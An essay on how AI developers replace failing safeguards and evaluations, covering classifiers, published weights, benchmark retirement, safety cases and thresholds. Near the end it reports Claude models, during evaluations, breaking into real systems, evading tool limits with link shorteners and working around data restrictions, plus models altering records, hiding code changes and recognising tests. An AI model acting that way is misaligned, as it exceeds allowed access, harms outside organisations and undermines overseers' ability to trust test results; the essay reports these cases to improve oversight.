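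A record of dependencies shows how far a failure might spread. Anthropic names some of Fable's classifiers in its billing rules, including those for biology and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists the same subjects for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Customers can't tell from this whether the products share a classifier or only a category, or whether a flaw in one affects the others. The developer's own record should show which classifiers the products share.

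The weaker model that answers flagged requests is a standby for the main model, not for the classifier. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the main model still receives it. The broad biology classifier from Fable 5's launch is closer to a standby for the classifier. A developer could keep a similar one for each dangerous subject and use it to block the whole subject while repairing the more precise classifier. Users would find this annoying, but most of the product would keep working.

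Cunningham and colleagues tested their final design on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It ran in the background, so the team could count the requests it would have refused without blocking any. Such a trial measures wrongful refusals well, because most users are harmless. It shows much less about security, because attackers are rare and hard to identify, so the team also needed testers who were trying to break the system.

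Removing the old safeguard is the step that differs most from cryptography. A request has to pass every filter that checks it, so keeping an old filter doesn't weaken the system the way keeping an old algorithm can. But it does add cost and block more legitimate requests. If two filters each wrongly stop 5,000 requests in ten million, together they could stop up to 10,000. A sensible rule would be to remove the old filter once testing shows that the new one catches everything the old one does. A product that still runs with only the old filter is more like a server that uses a broken algorithm, and the developer should set a firm date for upgrading it or shutting it down.

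### Models that people have downloaded

These preparations assume that the developer runs the model on its own servers. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can't update or recall those copies. They resemble devices whose startup code is in permanent memory, except that the owner of a downloaded model can change it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the classifiers, written policies and access limits normally stay on the developer's servers. A downloaded copy comes with the trained refusals, which are the hardest safeguard to replace, and any other protection depends on whoever runs the copy. If the refusals prove too weak, the developer can publish a better version, but people who want to misuse the old one have no reason to switch.

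The conservative approach that suits unchangeable chips also suits published model weights. Before publishing, a developer could assume that the model's refusals will eventually fail and consider whether the model would then be too dangerous, since a later repair won't help. A company that runs its own models can accept more risk that its safeguards will fail, because it can still change them after release.

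Companies that host downloaded models for their customers can place a classifier between the customers and the model, much as a gateway protects an old machine, and replace the classifier when necessary. A host can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard for free and use it with its own policy. The host also has some control over timing, since OpenAI can't withdraw or alter the host's copy before a replacement is ready. But the classifier protects only the service that uses it, not other copies of the model.

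### When no substitute is ready

A developer can change limits on access quickly only if it can already verify the facts those limits depend on. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, which no classifier could do, so it suspended both models for everyone.

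Other safeguards are hard to replace for technical reasons. Monitors check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace it. Anthropic's draft 0-to-4 scale for rating jailbreaks also accounts for missing substitutes by letting staff raise a rating if nobody can fix the problem soon.

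A developer without an adequate safeguard can still delay the product's release. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described steps the company had taken to slow down. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had found that the classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which was mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

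Anthropic had made the opposite choice for biology in June. It released Fable 5 with a crude classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A crude classifier was workable because Anthropic could block nearly all of biology and still offer a useful product. Cybersecurity is harder to block because programmers need help with security in their ordinary work.

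Holding back a model is also easier before release, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet. In June, customers lost a model that some had already started using. However, a pause at one company doesn't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model with weaker classifiers. Amodei argues that responsible practices put pressure on other companies to follow, because job candidates and customers notice them. His evidence is mainly his own experience of recruiting, and it's too early to tell whether competitors will copy this pause.

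The condition CyberScoop quotes includes neither a date nor a score that the classifiers must reach. A date would be a poor choice because the work may not be finished by then. Publishing a required score, with a limit on wrongful refusals, would let outsiders check whether the new classifiers were ready and make it harder for Anthropic to end the pause early under commercial pressure.

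## What would make AI evaluations replaceable?

A required score for Anthropic's classifiers would be only as reliable as the test that produced it, and developers have to replace tests too. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and developers use the results as evidence about its safety. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks so that people can compare scores. A benchmark can lose its value quickly. OpenAI published a well-known programming test in August 2024 and told people to stop using it 18 months later.

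### How a test stops supporting a claim

Suppose the company with the chemistry tutor asks its model 200 questions about making chemical weapons, and the model answers ten correctly. The company concludes that the model would be little help to someone trying to make one. This holds only if the questions cover the difficult parts of the work, the model did its best, and the scoring is right. Four common problems can undermine such a conclusion:

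| Problem | Effect on a test of dangerous abilities | Effect on a test of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The questions leak into the training data | The model looks more capable than it is | The model looks better behaved than it is |
| Scores reach the ceiling | Further gains don't show | Further improvements don't show |
| The scoring contains errors | Rejected correct answers hide an ability | Harmful answers may count as harmless |
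| The model recognises the test | It may hold back | It may behave better than usual |

If the 200 questions leak, the next model may answer 150 of them from memory, and the company will probably add safeguards it doesn't need. A leaked test of good behaviour may lead to the opposite error, where the company leaves out safeguards it needs.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had other evidence, such as the model's poor choices in a more open-ended research task.

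By September METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic about the next model, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It added a few tests of its own, such as Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a popular AI research competition. In November METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on that competition and what Anthropic had told it. METR quickly found substitutes for its exhausted tests, but one of them, the interview, is hard for outsiders to repeat.

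Tests of behaviour reach ceilings too. Anthropic tests models in scenarios where they could blackmail someone to get their way, and The Jerusalem Post reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score. The models may behave better in general, or they may have learned to handle only this kind of scenario. Anthropic has since published case studies of other failures, in which models altered records or hid a change to a program.

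Haiku 4.5 also recognised tests. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and because the set contained only variations on three stories, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but testers can't tell from the score whether it did.

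### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from repairs that programmers made to 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. It writes a change, and hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

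By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts:

| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
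|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct repair doesn't need | 49 | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't include that name, so a correct repair that gave the function a different name failed. Another test checked for three repairs when the description covered only one.

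The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, just above the best score at the time. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems of this kind that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it knew from the software's release history about a setting that the hidden tests required.

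OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this from only the problem's ID.

The leaks and the scoring errors made each other worse. Because the tests expected the function name used in the original repair, a model that had memorized that repair was more likely to pass than one that worked out its own and might choose another name. OpenAI concluded that the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, so it stopped publishing them and asked other developers to do the same.

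OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a substitute while it builds new tests. The same questioning revealed leaks there too, but much more rarely, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI picked problems for the audit that a model had struggled with, so the audit doesn't show that most of SWE-bench Verified was faulty. But those were the problems that separated the best models from one another, so faults in them did the most damage.

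### What an evaluation's identifier must cover

People can also change a benchmark without changing its name. Epoch AI, a research group, runs only 484 of the 500 problems in *SWE-bench Verified*, according to its page on the benchmark, which also labels it "Flawed". In February 2026 Epoch also made a major upgrade to its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Epoch's scores from January and March 2026 therefore come from different tests.

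A TLS cipher suite needs only a two-byte code, because a public standard fixes what the code means. An evaluation's identifier has to point to a longer record. The tutor company's might look like this:

```
Items:       weapons-chemistry, version 3, 200 questions
Scoring:     scoring code 1.4, name and version of grader model
Tools:       Python, no web search
Network:     blocked (checked at start of run)
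Effort:      3 attempts per question, at most 30 messages
Model:       tutor-2026-11-04, high reasoning setting
Safeguards:  classifier off
Framework:   name and release number
```

A change to any line can change the score. For example, a model that solves a task in 40% of single attempts will solve it at least once in three independent attempts with this probability:

1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%

The safeguards line would have helped the testers of Fable 5, who found that a weaker model had answered some of their questions.

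The network line matters because the setting can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access, but this search left out another set that also involved it. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. A record of the intended setting wouldn't have helped, because that setting was "blocked", so the record has to include what a check found when the test ran.

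### What Inspect standardises

A common interface makes it easier to replace one part of an evaluation and keep the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free framework developed with Meridian Labs, divides an evaluation into a dataset of questions, a solver that produces the answers, and a scorer that grades them. In simplified form, the tutor company's test might be:

```
Task(
  dataset = weapons_chemistry_v3,
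  solver  = agent(tools = [python], attempts = 3),
  scorer  = graded_by_model(),
  sandbox = "docker"
)
```

The sandbox is an isolated environment where the model can run programs. The tester chooses the model in a separate command, so the same test can run on models from more than 20 providers. If the questions leak, the company can replace the first line and keep the others, much as a program can switch cryptographic providers behind the same interface.

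Evaluators using Inspect still have to decide how many attempts are fair, which tools a model should get and when to stop it. Two laboratories could run this test in Inspect and get scores of 40% and 78% because the first allowed one attempt and the second allowed three.

With Inspect's standard model-graded scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester specifies a different grader. Under this default, replacing the model also replaces the grader, so a higher score could reflect more lenient grading rather than a more capable model. To compare two models, the tester should specify the same grader for both.

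The framework also changes. Release notes from the UK AI Security Institute list a fix that stops a model's commands from bypassing the transcript and the checks on output. Anyone who finds a fault in one of the ready-made tests for Inspect can report it to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* project. The maintainers ask for log files that show the problem so they can judge how serious it is.

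### Linking claims to tests

After withdrawing a test, a company has to find out which conclusions depended on it. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of the tutor's safety case could look like this:

```
Test A: weapons-chemistry questions
Test B: attempts to get past the classifier

Claim 1  The model can't guide a beginner through
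         making a chemical weapon.                     <-- A
Claim 2  The classifier stops nearly all requests
         for such guidance.                            <-- B
Claim 3  The few answers that get through would be
         of little use.                                <-- A, B
```

If the questions in Test A turn out to be faulty, software can follow the links and flag claims 1 and 3. Claim 2 is unaffected. The flagged claims may be true, but the company no longer has good evidence for them. It could block all questions about toxic chemicals until it has a new test. The list of links shows which claims depend on a test, just as a cryptographic inventory shows which systems depend on an algorithm.

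In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for advanced AI, which developers would revise throughout a system's life using software. Other industries are working on the same idea. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links measurements to the parts of a safety case for aircraft that taxi by themselves. It uses the measurements to revise the risk assessment, and outlines a formal check that the measurements and the safety case remain consistent. For AI, the software would also need to alert developers when a measurement disappears, because a withdrawn test produces no bad result that could prompt a revision.

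Anthropic's August risk report already sets out its argument in numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four other claims support it, and only one of them relies directly on Anthropic's alignment assessment of the current models. The others concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and the training that the current models received. If the alignment tests lost their value, the argument would be weaker but would still have support. The four claims aren't fully independent, though, because much of what Anthropic knows about earlier models presumably comes from similar tests.

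Anthropic has also revised a conclusion when the evidence changed. After the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Why a new test needs a new threshold

Suppose the tutor company uses a strict classifier with any model that scores 65% or more on its old weapons test. It writes a harder test and runs both on the same five models:

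| Model | Old test | New test | Strict classifier under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 12% | No |
| B | 48% | 21% | No |
| C | 60% | 33% | No |
| D | 70% | 42% | Yes |
| E | 82% | 58% | Yes |

If the company kept the 65% threshold for the new test, none of the five models would get the strict classifier, even though D and E haven't changed. To treat the models as before, the company would have to set the threshold above 33% and no higher than 42%. Linear interpolation between C and D gives 37.5%. Five models are too few to determine the exact number, so a cautious company might choose 34%.

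This works only if the company can still run the older models. If it had kept just model E, it would have only one pair of scores. Scaling the old threshold in proportion would give 65 × 58 ÷ 82, or about 46%, and a model like D would wrongly be exempted from the strict classifier. Developers therefore need to keep retired models in working order for testing, even after customers lose access to them. Outsiders can help with models whose weights are public, since anyone may have a copy.

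San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues note in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) that developers can immediately run a new benchmark on models tested on the old one, because they don't have to train a model for it. This makes a benchmark cheaper and faster to replace than training data.

The comparison misleads if the old scores are wrong. If E had memorised the old questions, the company should leave it out or rely on models trained before the leak. Comparison is also harder when models reach the maximum score. Anthropic's recent models all have perfect scores on the blackmail scenarios, so testing whether new scenarios detect the same tendency requires older models that failed the old ones. Matching the scores also preserves any mistake in the original threshold, so experts still have to decide what a beginner could do with the help of a model that scores 34%.

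### Naming a test or a capability

A developer can change tests more easily if its safety policy doesn't name them. Anthropic's system cards describe its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by capability. A model at the CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that is attributable to AI. Anthropic can replace every test it uses to assess models against these thresholds without changing the thresholds themselves.

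The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) takes a similar approach. It names risks that developers must assess, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and calls for state-of-the-art evaluations without prescribing particular benchmarks.

This flexibility makes the thresholds harder to check. The company decides which tests show that a model has reached CB-2, and it could switch to tests with more reassuring results. Outsiders could easily verify a threshold of 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but a company using that threshold would have had to amend its policy in February 2026 or keep using a faulty score.

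Housley's advice on mandatory algorithms suggests a compromise. A developer could define the capability in its main policy and list the current tests, their versions and their thresholds in a separate public document. The developer could then replace a test quickly, and the public could still see the change and the reasons for it.

### Retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure for withdrawing benchmarks. They give seven grounds: scores near the ceiling, leaked items, statistical bias, too many labelling errors, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold, and words whose meaning has changed. For example, an earlier study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The proposal doesn't set numerical limits for any of these grounds.

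Whoever retires a benchmark would publish a report identifying the affected version and giving the reasons, a timetable, any alternatives, and instructions for interpreting old results. If only some items are faulty, they could retire those and give the rest a new version number. The benchmark's makers could appeal, and researchers could still use the old version for authorised purposes. San Joaquin and colleagues use "deprecate" more strictly than NIST does. They want people to stop using a deprecated benchmark for current and future models, whereas NIST lets people keep using a deprecated algorithm if they accept the risk.

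For AI evaluations to be replaceable, someone other than model developers and benchmark maintainers must also be able to retire them. Developers have little reason to retire a test that makes their models look good, and some benchmarks have no maintainers left. A government body such as the EU's AI Office could keep a public list of retired benchmarks and require companies to update their model documentation.

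The opposite incentive is more dangerous for safety tests. A company might claim to have found flaws in a test just as its new model is about to cross the threshold. Published evidence and independent reviewers would make this harder. The company could also commit in advance to treating the model as over the threshold until a replacement test is ready.

San Joaquin and colleagues illustrated their proposal with a fictional notice retiring the original SWE-bench, with an announcement in May 2025 and an end date in November. The recommended alternative was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned three months after that end date. Six months' notice is reasonable for a test that is merely outdated but too long for a safety test whose answers have leaked. The proposal allows immediate notices for critical problems.

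### Turning off the internet in October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which changed many tests at once. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists what had gone wrong: Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

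A more serious case had come from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice for cybersecurity tests but no longer is.

Many evaluations, such as chemistry questions, don't need the internet, so the suspension doesn't affect them. But Anthropic had deliberately enabled access in some tests to grade Claude on real-world tasks. Its staff now have to postpone those tests or build copies of the websites. Scores on the copies aren't directly comparable with earlier scores from the live internet, and nobody can run a new model on both during the suspension. Staff could instead run older models on the copies and compare the results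 with those models' stored live scores, if they still have the models and a full record of the settings. A model may also recognise more easily that a copied website is part of a test.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's suspension of web access will last until the company confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

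The condition would be easier to check if Anthropic published a definition of "reliably", such as the share of attempts the tools must block. The company says its new tools blocked every case in its October report. Its staff already knew about those cases, so a better test would include kinds of misbehaviour the tools' developers haven't seen.
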